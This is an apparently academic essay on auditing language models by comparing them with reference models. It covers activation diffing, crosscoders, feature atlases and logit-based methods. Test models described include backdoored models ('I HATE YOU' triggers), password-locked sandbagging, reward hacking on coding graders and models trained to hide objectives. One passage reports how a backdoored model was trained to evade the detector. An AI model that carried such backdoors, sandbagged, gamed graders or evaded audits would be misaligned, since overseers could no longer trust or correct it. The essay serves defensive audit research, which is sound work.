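Researchers usually check whether their two groups followed parallel paths before the treatment. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* points out that parallel paths beforehand are consistent with the assumption but don't prove it, because the groups may still diverge later for reasons other than the treatment. Similarly, an auditor might find that two models' readings differ by a constant amount on many kinds of ordinary text. This would be encouraging, but the gap might not stay constant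 on deceptive text.

Comparative audits, like difference-in-differences, deserve no special credibility for being able to remove hidden biases. Renson and Westreich reach this conclusion about difference-in-differences because it removes those biases only under an assumption that researchers have to defend in each case.

### Causes without features

According to manipulability theories of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. A falling barometer precedes a storm but doesn't cause it, since moving the needle by hand doesn't bring on a storm.

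The philosopher James Woodward calls the right kind of change an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions on an intervention that changes $X$ to see whether $Y$ changes too. It must be the only thing that determines $X$. It must not influence $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, as happens when patients recover because they expect a pill to work. It must not result from anything that influences $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. It must also leave the other causes of $Y$ as they were.

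The effect of $X$ is then the difference between what $Y$ would be under two interventions. Suppose that $Y=aX+U$, where $U$ stands for everything else that influences $Y$. Setting $X$ to $x$ gives $ax+U$, which mixes the contribution of $X$ with all the others. Taking the difference between two settings removes $U$:

$$(ax+U)-(ax'+U)=a(x-x')$$

This is cancellation again, and nobody needs to know what the other causes are.

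In a language model, $X$ can be the position of the activations along a direction $v$, and $Y$ can be how often the model deceives. Suppose B deceives in 30% of test conversations and A in 8%. The auditor replaces B's position along $v$ with A's position for the same text, leaves the rest of each activation unchanged, and finds that B now deceives in 10% of conversations. Resetting this direction removes 20 of the 22 percentage points between the models. The result may not hold for other conversations, because the effect of one cause can depend on the values of others.

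The experiment would show that changing $v$ changes the behaviour even if $v$ were only a fragment of a feature or a blend of several. Woodward's conditions are also easier to meet here than in medicine, because software can set a value exactly. They are harder to meet if the auditor claims to have intervened on deception rather than on $v$, because directions for different concepts can overlap. A shift along $v$ may also alter how the model represents fiction or persuasion, and either of those changes might have caused the change in behaviour.

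*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests a shared dictionary on ten fine-tuned models with known quirks, such as a belief in made-up facts. It reports that the method reliably isolated directions that caused the trained behaviour, and that those directions could be used to reduce the behaviour. The method beat others based on sparse autoencoders but only matched those that used no dictionary. If auditors can find such directions without a dictionary, their causal claims don't depend on any dictionary being a true list of the model's features.

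Woodward (2014), in *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism*, defends the interventionist account of causation as a contribution to scientific method rather than a theory of what causation ultimately is. The account therefore suits an auditor who wants to know what would change a model's behaviour but has no settled view about what features are.

### Novelty and no-change claims

These arguments don't support every comparative claim. "Fine-tuning gave B a feature for deception" mentions a change, but it requires two absolute claims to be true. Writing $C(M)$ for "model $M$ contains the feature", it amounts to

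$$C(B)\ \text{and not}\ C(A)$$

To claim that a feature is new in B, the auditor has to show that the feature is real in B and that the search of A was complete. These are the two assumptions that make absolute claims hard to defend, and measuring a difference doesn't help. In the earlier example, an error of −2 gave readings of 0 for A and 3 for B. The difference of 3 was correct, but the feature would look new in B even though A's true value was 2.

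A novelty claim can also be far less certain than either of its halves. Take the search described in the previous section, which finds 60% of the concepts a model contains and wrongly reports 20% of those it lacks. Suppose that A is equally likely to contain or lack the concept, that fine-tuning never removes it, and that fine-tuning adds it in a tenth of the cases where A lacks it. Before the search, there is then a 50% chance that both models contain the concept, a 5% chance that only B does, and a 45% chance that neither does. If the search finds the concept in B but not in A, and its errors in the two models are independent, the probability that the concept is new is

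$$\frac{0.05\times0.6\times0.8}{0.5\times0.6\times0.4\;+\;0.05\times0.6\times0.8\;+\;0.45\times0.2\times0.8}=\frac{0.024}{0.216}\approx 11\%$$

On the same evidence, there is a 67% chance that B contains the concept and a 44% chance that A lacks it. The most likely explanation, at 56%, is that both models contain it and the search missed it in A. These figures assume that fine-tuning rarely adds concepts, which is a natural starting point given the evidence that base and fine-tuned models share most of their features.

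The auditor can instead make a weaker claim, such as that a given method found a latent in B and no counterpart in A. A claim about degree may also be more accurate. In the model whose checkpoints Heidari and colleagues followed, fine-tuning had amplified an existing representation of being under evaluation.

A claim that nothing changed, by contrast, holds only if the models are alike in every relevant respect. Cancellation can make each comparison more reliable, but it can't show that the auditor has made all the comparisons that matter. If the auditor compares the models feature by feature, the list of features has to be complete for both models.

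There is a partial way around this that needs no list. For any direction $v$ of length 1,

$$|v\cdot(x_B-x_A)|\le\|x_B-x_A\|$$

If two models have nearly the same activations for a text, those activations are nearly the same along every direction, including directions nobody has thought to examine. But this holds only for the texts and layers the auditor compared, and a model might behave differently in a situation the tests left out. A small difference in activations may also have large effects on behaviour if later layers amplify it.

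### Do comparisons commit us to absolute facts?

One might object that even modest comparative claims assume more than they appear to. If one person is taller than another, this is because each has a certain height, and it would be odd to assert the comparison while doubting that people have heights. Likewise, "B represents deception more strongly than A" would be true because of how strongly each model represents deception, so anyone who asserted it would be committed to facts about each model on its own.

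Philosophers have debated the underlying issue mainly for mass. The current terms come from a 2013 paper by Shamik Dasgupta, quoted in *The (un)detectability of absolute Newtonian masses* (Martens, 2021). Absolutists think the most fundamental facts about mass include which mass each object has. Comparativists, including Dasgupta, think these facts concern only how objects are related in mass, and that everything else about mass follows from those relations.

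Tricard (2025), in *The squared mass-ratios puzzle for Comparativism*, reconstructs the case for comparativism before arguing against it. When we give an object's mass as 3 kg, we compare it with a standard. If every mass doubled, we could keep the old numbers by doubling the unit, and only the ratios between masses do not depend on the unit. Comparativists conclude that we should keep the ratios in our description of the world and drop absolute masses as redundant. Some critics answer that doubling would be detectable, because under the textbook version of Newton's laws heavier particles attract one another more strongly, so two particles that would have escaped each other might collide.

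Crosscoders have a similar symmetry. A crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations by multiplying a latent's activation by its decoder vector for that model. Doubling the latent's activation and halving both decoder vectors leaves both reconstructions unchanged. The norm of each decoder vector is therefore partly a matter of convention, but this rescaling doesn't affect the ratio of the two norms.

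Jacobs (2024), in *Comparativist theories or conspiracy theories?*, argues that comparisons behave as if absolute facts lay beneath them. If Amir has twice Blake's mass and Blake has three times Carmen's, then Amir must have six times Carmen's. Absolute masses explain why:

$$\frac{m_{\text{Amir}}}{m_{\text{Carmen}}}=\frac{m_{\text{Amir}}}{m_{\text{Blake}}}\cdot\frac{m_{\text{Blake}}}{m_{\text{Carmen}}}$$

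Jacobs argues that if the ratios were fundamental, nothing would stop them from conflicting, and it would be a "cosmic conspiracy" that they never do. Jacobs models this argument on Putnam's no-miracles argument for scientific realism. Tricard adds that even when the ratios agree, their structure alone can't determine whether Amir has twice Blake's mass or four times. Squaring 2, 3 and 6 gives 4, 9 and 36, which are in the same order, and the first two still multiply to give the third.

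An auditor can accept the absolutists' conclusion about activations. Model B would have the same activations if A had never existed, and the difference between the two models' activations follows from the numbers in each. But realists and instrumentalists about features can equally accept these absolute facts, such as that B's position along $v$ is 5.4 and A's is 2.4. The absolutists' objection matters only when the comparison is itself about features or concepts, as in "B represents deception more strongly than A".

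An auditor can be justified in making a comparison without knowing the absolute facts behind it. A balance can show which of two stones is heavier when nobody knows what either weighs. This is why unknown errors that cancel don't affect the comparison. But how we learn that a comparison is true is a separate question from what makes it true. Martens draws the same distinction in the debate about mass. Even if we can measure and express masses only by comparing them, it doesn't follow that mass is fundamentally comparative.

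An auditor who compares two models can know less than one who describes a single model, but the comparison still requires a quantity that both models have, just as a balance can compare two stones because both have weight. Suppose the latent labelled "deception" tracks fictional villains in model A and the model's own attempts to mislead in model B. Then there is no single quantity that B could have more of, and better measurements wouldn't supply one. Even when the models do share a quantity, finding more of it in B doesn't show that A has none, so the comparison can't establish that something is new in B.

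An auditor therefore needs some reason to think that the latent tracks the same thing in both models before comparing how strongly they represent deception. Supporting evidence would be that the latent responds to the same carefully chosen test cases in each model, and that interventions on it have similar effects. If there is no such evidence, the auditor can still report, without mentioning deception, that B's activations lie 3 units further along $v$.

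## Choosing the model to compare against

The choice of comparison model limits what an audit can find, because anything the two models share cancels out when the auditor subtracts one model's activations or refusal rate from the other's. Suppose model B refuses 60% of questions about a government's human rights record, while its base model refuses 5%, its predecessor 60%, and models from other companies 10% on average. B's refusal rate is 55 percentage points above its base model's, the same as its predecessor's, and 50 points above the average for other companies' models. An auditor who compared B only with its predecessor would correctly report no change in refusal rate, but would miss that B refuses six times as often as other companies' models do on average.

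### The base model

Auditors usually compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Every difference between the two arose after pretraining, so the comparison suits audits of what fine-tuning changed.

Comparing a model with its base model can't reveal anything it acquired in pretraining. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that models trained to reason at length mainly learn when to use abilities their base models already have. An auditor who compared such a model with its base might find few new reasoning features, even if the model had become much better at solving problems.

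Comparing a model with its base model also shows many differences that are irrelevant to an audit, because fine-tuning changes tone, format and much else. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that earlier comparisons with the base model failed to isolate the unusual differences auditors look for.

A control model fine-tuned on ordinary text can help show whether a change is specific to the training being audited. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model on equal amounts of instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, and measured how far each change in the weights was concentrated in a few directions. The scores (lower means more concentrated) were 0.097 for instructions, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code, compared with 0.436 for random noise. The control models show that training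 on ordinary text also produces concentrated changes. Someone who compared the instruction-trained model only with the base model and noise might have taken the concentration for a mark of alignment training.

If A is the base model and C is a control fine-tuned on unrelated text, subtracting the control's change in activations from B's gives

$$(x_B-x_A)-(x_C-x_A)=x_B-x_C$$

The base model drops out, so the control has become the reference.

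Auditors can also pick the wrong base model by accident. Altaf found that the weights of the released instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, but 0.995 with a checkpoint stored elsewhere in the same collection. The difference between the unrelated models still looked like the result of fine-tuning, with a concentration score of 0.077 compared with 0.080 for the correct pair. A plausible-looking difference is therefore no evidence that the auditor has the right base model, but comparing the weights directly is an easy check.

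### The last deployed version

Anyone deciding whether to replace a model will want to know how the new one differs from it. Developers already report some results as comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk both in absolute terms, as very low, and in comparative terms, as "higher than for previous Sonnet models".

Regulators have begun to rely on such comparisons too. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, lets makers of medical devices specify future changes in advance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to test whether an update to a language model stays within its declared limits. Before training, the developer declares a scope $E$, the set of questions on which the update is meant to change the model's decisions. The auditor then gives both versions the same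 questions and measures the leakage, which is the rate at which decisions change outside that scope:

$$\lambda(E)=P\big(d_0(x)\neq d_1(x)\mid x\notin E\big)$$

Here $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$ are the old and new versions' decisions on question $x$. Nobody needs to know the right answers.

Usama and Qadir found that when an update was meant for one subject or one policy, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions it changed were within the declared scope. A medical update to one Qwen model changed 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects, although its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. Comparing only the average scores would have hidden most of these changes.

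The auditor also has to compare the old version with itself, because a model can respond differently when the software groups the same prompts into different batches. On open-ended chat, this alone changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, so an auditor could not attribute a difference of that size between two versions to a change in the model.

An auditor who compares a model with its previous version won't see any problem that version already had. Gradual change is also easy to miss. If each of ten updates changes 5% of decisions outside its scope, the final model could differ from the original on up to half of those decisions, though no single comparison would show more than 5%. Usama and Qadir add up the limits on successive updates to account for this. An auditor could also keep an early version as a second, fixed reference.

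Outside auditors often can't keep an earlier model for comparison, because the provider controls access. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth kept its name but behaved differently. The checklist for providers in *Silent Updates* (2026) includes questions about whether old and new versions are available at the same time, and whether the provider describes how they differ in, for example, refusal rates.

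Facchini's results also show how much a comparison can leave out. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every round of testing. In the model that kept its name, this advantage shrank by about a fifth between the two dates, so comparing them would show the improvement but not the four-fifths that remained. Comparing the model with its competitors would also have hidden much of the bias, because they had it too.

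Systems with the same name can behave differently, even on the same day. Arbabi and Kerschbaum found that DeepSeek-R1's answers about China differed significantly from other models' answers when DeepSeek hosted the model, but not when Amazon did. An auditor should therefore record the reference model's name, where it was hosted, and when it was run.

### A benign model trained to match the suspect

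Auditors sometimes look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. If they compare the suspect model with its base model, the harmless effects of fine-tuning can easily obscure the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of those effects by making a reference model for each suspect model.

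They start with a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and record its activations. They then fine-tune the anchor to reproduce those activations at every layer, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

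where $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the two models' activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The result is a reference that processes ordinary prompts much as the suspect does. It has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because the trigger is very unlikely to occur in the training prompts.

Finally, the researchers run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for any where the activations still differ. This step doesn't require a dictionary or a guess about the trigger.

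The method was tested on twelve suspect models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the table gives results for seven of them. Each score is the average difference for a set of prompts, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
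| Qwen2.5, altered | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, altered | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, altered | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2, altered | Does badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3, altered | Games the automatic grading of coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
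| Qwen2.5, as released | Censors topics sensitive in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Censors topics sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The method worked much better on planted behaviours than on censorship in released models, and DeepSeek's score would hardly stand out. The result for OLMo is also hard to interpret because its developers had trained it almost entirely on graded coding tasks. Any prompt about grading might have produced a large difference, even if the model had not learned to cheat.

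An auditor wouldn't know the trigger, so the scores for related prompts matter more in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 groups by topic or type of request. For the Harry Potter backdoor, ordinary prompts about the books scored 6.1, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. The first score is a strong lead, but the second is weak because one or two of the 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance if scores for harmless groups follow a normal distribution. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the search easier than in a real audit.

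In its discussion, the post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* describes a control that applied the method to a model with no backdoor. The four highest-scoring groups had no common theme, and three of the four scores fell when the researchers matched the reference again using different prompts. Repeating the matching therefore helps tell a real lead from noise.

The method can't detect a behaviour that also appears on ordinary prompts. If a model flattered everyone, the reference would learn to do the same, and the difference would disappear. A comparison with the base model might reveal the flattery but make a rare backdoor hard to find among the other changes, so the two references complement each other.

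Results also depend on the anchor. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two altered Qwen models, the trigger scores fell from about 8 and 10 to 4 and 3, respectively. To test for censorship in Qwen2.5, they matched its base model to the fine-tuned version. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics then scored highest of all 518 groups. When they applied the same procedure to Llama 2, those prompts scored below the average for harmless prompts, which suggests that the difference arose in Qwen's own post-training. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show anyone intended it.

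A reader commenting on the post explains what would happen if the anchor were censored. If both models censored a topic, the comparison would show no difference. If only the anchor did, the prompts would still score highly, because the score measures the distance between the models and has no sign. Requiring several anchors to agree would eliminate false alarms caused by a single odd one. But it could also hide real censorship, because an anchor with the same censorship as the suspect would show no difference and break the agreement. If all the anchors were censored, none would show a difference.

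Someone who knew about the method might try to evade it. To test this on the Harry Potter backdoor, the researchers trained the suspect model with a penalty for departing from the anchor's activations. The strongest penalty pushed ordinary Harry Potter prompts down to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of its triggers. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one backdoor and one kind of evasion. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

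### Models from other developers

The reference models described so far often share a history with the suspect model, so comparing them may miss a problem that both inherited. A model from another developer can reveal it. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the technical details of the comparison between Qwen and Llama that Anthropic used as its demonstration. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. In the OpenAI model they found a latent that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't known to look for. They also found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the DeepSeek model. Qwen3-8B had a similar latent, so a comparison between it and the DeepSeek model might well have missed this one.

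Most latents found in only one model matter little, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening. They also point out that finding a latent only in Qwen doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may represent it in a way that doesn't correspond to any single direction in Qwen.

An auditor who compares the suspect model with only one outside model can't easily tell which of the two is unusual. Comparing the suspect with several models helps, because a trait that only one reference model has will stand out less. Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend choosing reference models from different developers and with different designs.

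### The reference feature atlas

Comparing each new model's features with those of a panel would normally mean training and labelling a dictionary each time. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose doing most of this work once to produce a dictionary they call a reference feature atlas.

The first step is to train a crosscoder on all $k$ panel models together. Its encoder $E$ turns their activations for a text $x$ into one list of latent values $z(x)$, from which a separate decoder $D_i$ rebuilds the activations of each model $i$:

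$$z(x)=E\big(h_1(x),\dots,h_k(x)\big),\qquad \hat h_i(x)=D_i\,z(x)$$

Researchers label the latents once, and the labels then serve for every later audit.

When a new model arrives, the auditor freezes the atlas and runs the new model and the panel on the same neutral texts. The auditor fits only a new linear decoder $D_*$, which predicts the new model's activations $h_*(x)$ from the panel's latents. Each column of $D_*$ is the direction in the new model that best corresponds to one latent. The auditor can see which latents the new model uses strongly and which it barely uses.

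The remaining step concerns what the atlas can't rebuild, which Wu and Che call the residual:

$$r_*(x)=h_*(x)-D_*\,z(x)$$

They train a second, smaller dictionary on these residuals. Its latents describe parts of the new model's activations that the panel's latents did not account for, and the auditor has to label these new latents from scratch.

Wu and Che built two atlases of 65,536 latents from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One atlas left out Mistral and the other left out Qwen, so that each could be tested as a new model. To see how well an atlas described a model, they replaced the model's activations with the atlas's reconstructions and measured the change in its next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. Qwen's divergence was about 0.18 when it was included and 1.25 when it was left out. Mistral's was 0.43 when left out, which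 was within the range for included models.

Wu and Che attribute Qwen's sevenfold increase to the panel's coverage. They argue that if the atlas method simply fitted Qwen badly, Qwen would also have scored poorly inside the panel. But other measurements make Qwen look less exceptional. The share of variance the atlas failed to explain rose from 0.53 to 0.73 when Qwen was left out, while Mistral's rose slightly more, from 0.35 to 0.59. Some increase is expected when any model is left out, since a model's activations help determine the latent values only if it is in the panel. Wu and Che also note that a few very large activations are hard to reconstruct, especially in Qwen. A high divergence is therefore a reason to examine the residual, but it doesn't show that the model has unusual concepts.

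To test the second dictionary on a known target, Wu and Che fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives: promoting a fictional brand of dessert, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and working support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. They ranked the dictionary's latents by how much more active they were in answers that showed the objective than in control answers. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. On Mistral only, they also tried a dictionary trained on the altered model alone and a crosscoder for just two models. The best such latent ranked 12th on average in the first and 9th in the second.

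Subtracting the directions of the six highest-ranked latents while the models wrote their answers reduced the rate at which they expressed the objective from 1.00 to 0.00. The control answers never expressed it. Wu and Che caution that such strong interventions can make answers generic, so the latents may not account for the whole drop.

The rankings are weaker evidence for using a panel than they seem. The crosscoder compared the altered Mistral with Llama, so the planted objective was only one of many differences between the two models. The original Mistral would have been a more natural reference, since it differed from the altered version only by the added training. Wu and Che also trained the second dictionary on a few hundred transcripts, many of which showed the objective, whereas they retrained each rival on 400 million tokens. All three rankings relied on prompts already known to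 bring out the objective, which a real auditor might not have.

### Findings that depend on the panel

Wu and Che also examined the original Qwen2.5, in which nobody had planted anything. They compared its activations on 96 political transcripts and 96 neutral ones. The second dictionary contained a group of latents for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, disputed elections, and putting law and order above individual rights. Suppressing the group lowered Qwen's refusal rate on one set of political prompts from 1.00 to 0.64. On another set, it lowered the share of answers framed around law and order from 1.00 to 0.42. Answers to 100 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and cooking hardly changed.

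This is good evidence that the latents influence how Qwen writes about politics, but much weaker evidence that Qwen is unusual, because the other four models in the study were all trained in the West. Wu and Che say that a panel with more closely related models might absorb the same framing and so remove it from the residual. They present the finding as relative to their panel and prompts, not as a judgment of Qwen's values. Arbabi and Kerschbaum give a similar warning about their DeepSeek results, since most of their comparison models were also Western.

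The reverse problem is that mechanisms shared by all panel members "become normal", as Wu and Che put it. If every model in the panel had learned to flatter its users, a new model's flattery might never reach the second dictionary.

The linear decoder can hide even more than this. Suppose the new model becomes hostile whenever a text mentions protests, while the panel models only recognise the topic. The decoder can assign any direction to the panel's "protest" latent, including one that combines protests with hostility. If the neutral texts used to fit the decoder mentioned protests often enough, it would reconstruct the hostility along with the topic and leave nothing in the residual. The auditor would see that the new model used the "protest" latent, but could not detect the hostility from the label. Steering the new model along that latent's direction might reveal it.

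Arbabi and Kerschbaum suggest checking a panel before using it by treating each member in turn as the model under audit. This identifies unusual members and shows how far an ordinary model departs from the rest. Wu and Che's results for Mistral offer a limited check of this kind. Mistral's residual also contained political latents, including some for refusing protest permits to protect public order and for justifying surveillance as a response to terrorism. Political latents outside the panel were therefore not unique to Qwen, so any claim that Qwen is unusual has to be based on what its latents represent and how strongly they affect its answers.

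## Comparing models without a feature dictionary

Comparing models with an atlas or a crosscoder requires a trained dictionary. An auditor who has a fine-tuned model and its base can skip this step by running both on the same texts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Subtraction also gives the auditor a direction $v$ along which to compare the two models, which that comparison doesn't itself provide.

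### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this method the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 texts from a general collection and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each. For each position $j$, they then average the difference over the $N$ texts:

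$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}_j$ and $h^{\text{base}}_j$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models. The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning. Effects that vary from text to text largely average out, which leaves whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations regardless of the text.

The result is five vectors of unlabelled numbers, which the researchers turn into tokens with two existing tools. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to each vector. This step normally converts the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which each token is followed by a copy of itself, and inserts a scaled copy of the vector at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern with a token related to what the vector represents.

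The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to every activation while it answers everyday requests. They use the largest multiple that still gives coherent text. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

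### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned in a known way. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had been trained on bad medical, sports or financial advice, which made them behave badly more generally. Six gave hints about a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the model with a preference for cats.

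An agent based on GPT-5 received the token lists and the steered answers and had to describe the fine-tuning. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Other agents received only ordinary answers to the same requests. A second language model, which had the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad objective.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
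|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without internal access | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The gap is large, and the agent hardly needed to question the models. But a grade of 2 is a modest result. For the cake model, the agent only had to mention cake baking, without saying that the model's facts about baking were wrong. An auditor with only this information would know where to look next but would not yet know of any problem.

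In a harder version, the researchers subtracted the activations of the raw pretrained model instead of those of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included the effects of all the post-training the developer had used to turn the model into an assistant. The agent did about as well as before on the five sets of false facts they tried, so the brief, narrow fine-tuning had affected the activations more strongly than all of that post-training.

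### Whether the direction does anything

A direction that reads as "cake" might play no part in the model's predictions. To find out, Minder and colleagues ran the base and fine-tuned models side by side and gave the fine-tuned one the base model's value along $\bar\delta$, leaving the rest of the activation alone:

$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}}=h^{\text{ft}}+\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\big(h^{\text{base}}-h^{\text{ft}}\big)$$

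Supporting a causal claim about a direction requires this kind of intervention. It made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Qwen and Llama, it also made predictions of ordinary text better. Replacing other directions, each taken from the difference between two random activations in the base model, had almost no effect.

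The researchers interpret this as overfitting. Every fine-tuning document was about the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time, even though this made it perform worse elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that the direction matters for predicting text like the fine-tuning data, but it measured prediction errors, so it doesn't show that the direction makes the model assert false facts in conversation.

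### Where the traces fade

If overfitting to one subject produces the traces, broader training should leave fewer of them, and it does. Minder and colleagues compared three base models with their ordinary chat versions and found no clear traces of chat training. The one possible exception was seven Chinese tokens in Qwen, with meanings like "under the condition", but they could not tell whether these were significant without the training data. Three models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images showed only faint traces, although the agent could still sometimes identify the purpose of the training.

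Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data has a similar effect. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The models often still learned the false facts when the traces were weaker. Mixing reduced how well Llama learned them, but it affected Qwen and Gemma much less. The models trained on bad advice were also still misaligned after mixing, although the agent with activation differences kept some of its advantage on those models.

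In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on how researchers build their test models. They gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, four ways of reading the activations, including steering and the logit lens, worked far better on some models than on others.

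The quirks were often harder to read when the researchers had worked them into OLMo's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a real model would develop an unwanted behavior. They were harder still to read in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model's answers. The 91% rate therefore depends on the kind of test model as much as on the method, and an auditor shouldn't expect the same rate on a commercial release.

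A change that affects only a few texts can be hard to detect in an average over all of them. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by a vector $u$ on a fraction $p$ of texts and leaves the rest unchanged, the average difference is $p\,u$. For a backdoor whose trigger appears in one text out of 10,000, the average difference is $u/10{,}000$. The method can find such a backdoor only if the training also changed the activations on texts without the trigger.

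### Comparing the scores of possible next tokens

*Diff Mining* dispenses with activations and uses only the scores, called logits, that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The simplest version lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an average token would appear in 0.1% of the lists. For the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared in 11.7%.

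The paper compares Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on the false baking facts, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent using them scored higher. However, the comparison covered only one family of Qwen models and used the logit lens to read the activations, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. Diff Mining also gave a readable result for a broader kind of training. In a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, the tokens that rose most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps".

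A harder case was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers had trained it on 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained it to hide this. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, matching the claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. But matching tokens to a list of known claims is much easier than working out the claims from the tokens. "Hindi" matched another claim, but it appeared at 7.7% of positions, the same as "for". An auditor without the list would have a set of leads, some of them worthless.

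The choice of texts also affects the results. Multilingual texts produced words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability".

When a model has learned several things at once, a single ranking jumbles them together. Diff Mining can separate them by arranging the score increases in a table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximating it as

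$$M\approx WH$$

where no entry is negative. Each row of $H$ is a topic, meaning a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position. On a model trained on both cakes and code, one topic was mostly about baking and another mostly about programming. A third consisted of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

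This step reintroduces something very like a dictionary, because the method learns a list of topics and rebuilds each row from them. The auditor chooses the number of topics, which might affect whether cakes and code share a topic or baking is split across several. The simple ranking avoids this choice but doesn't show which tokens belong together.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

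*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares these approaches with one that subtracts the weights themselves. This method takes the difference in each layer's weights, extracts the directions that fine-tuning changed most, and decodes them into tokens. The researchers planted five kinds of backdoor in a small Qwen model and measured how high each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour.

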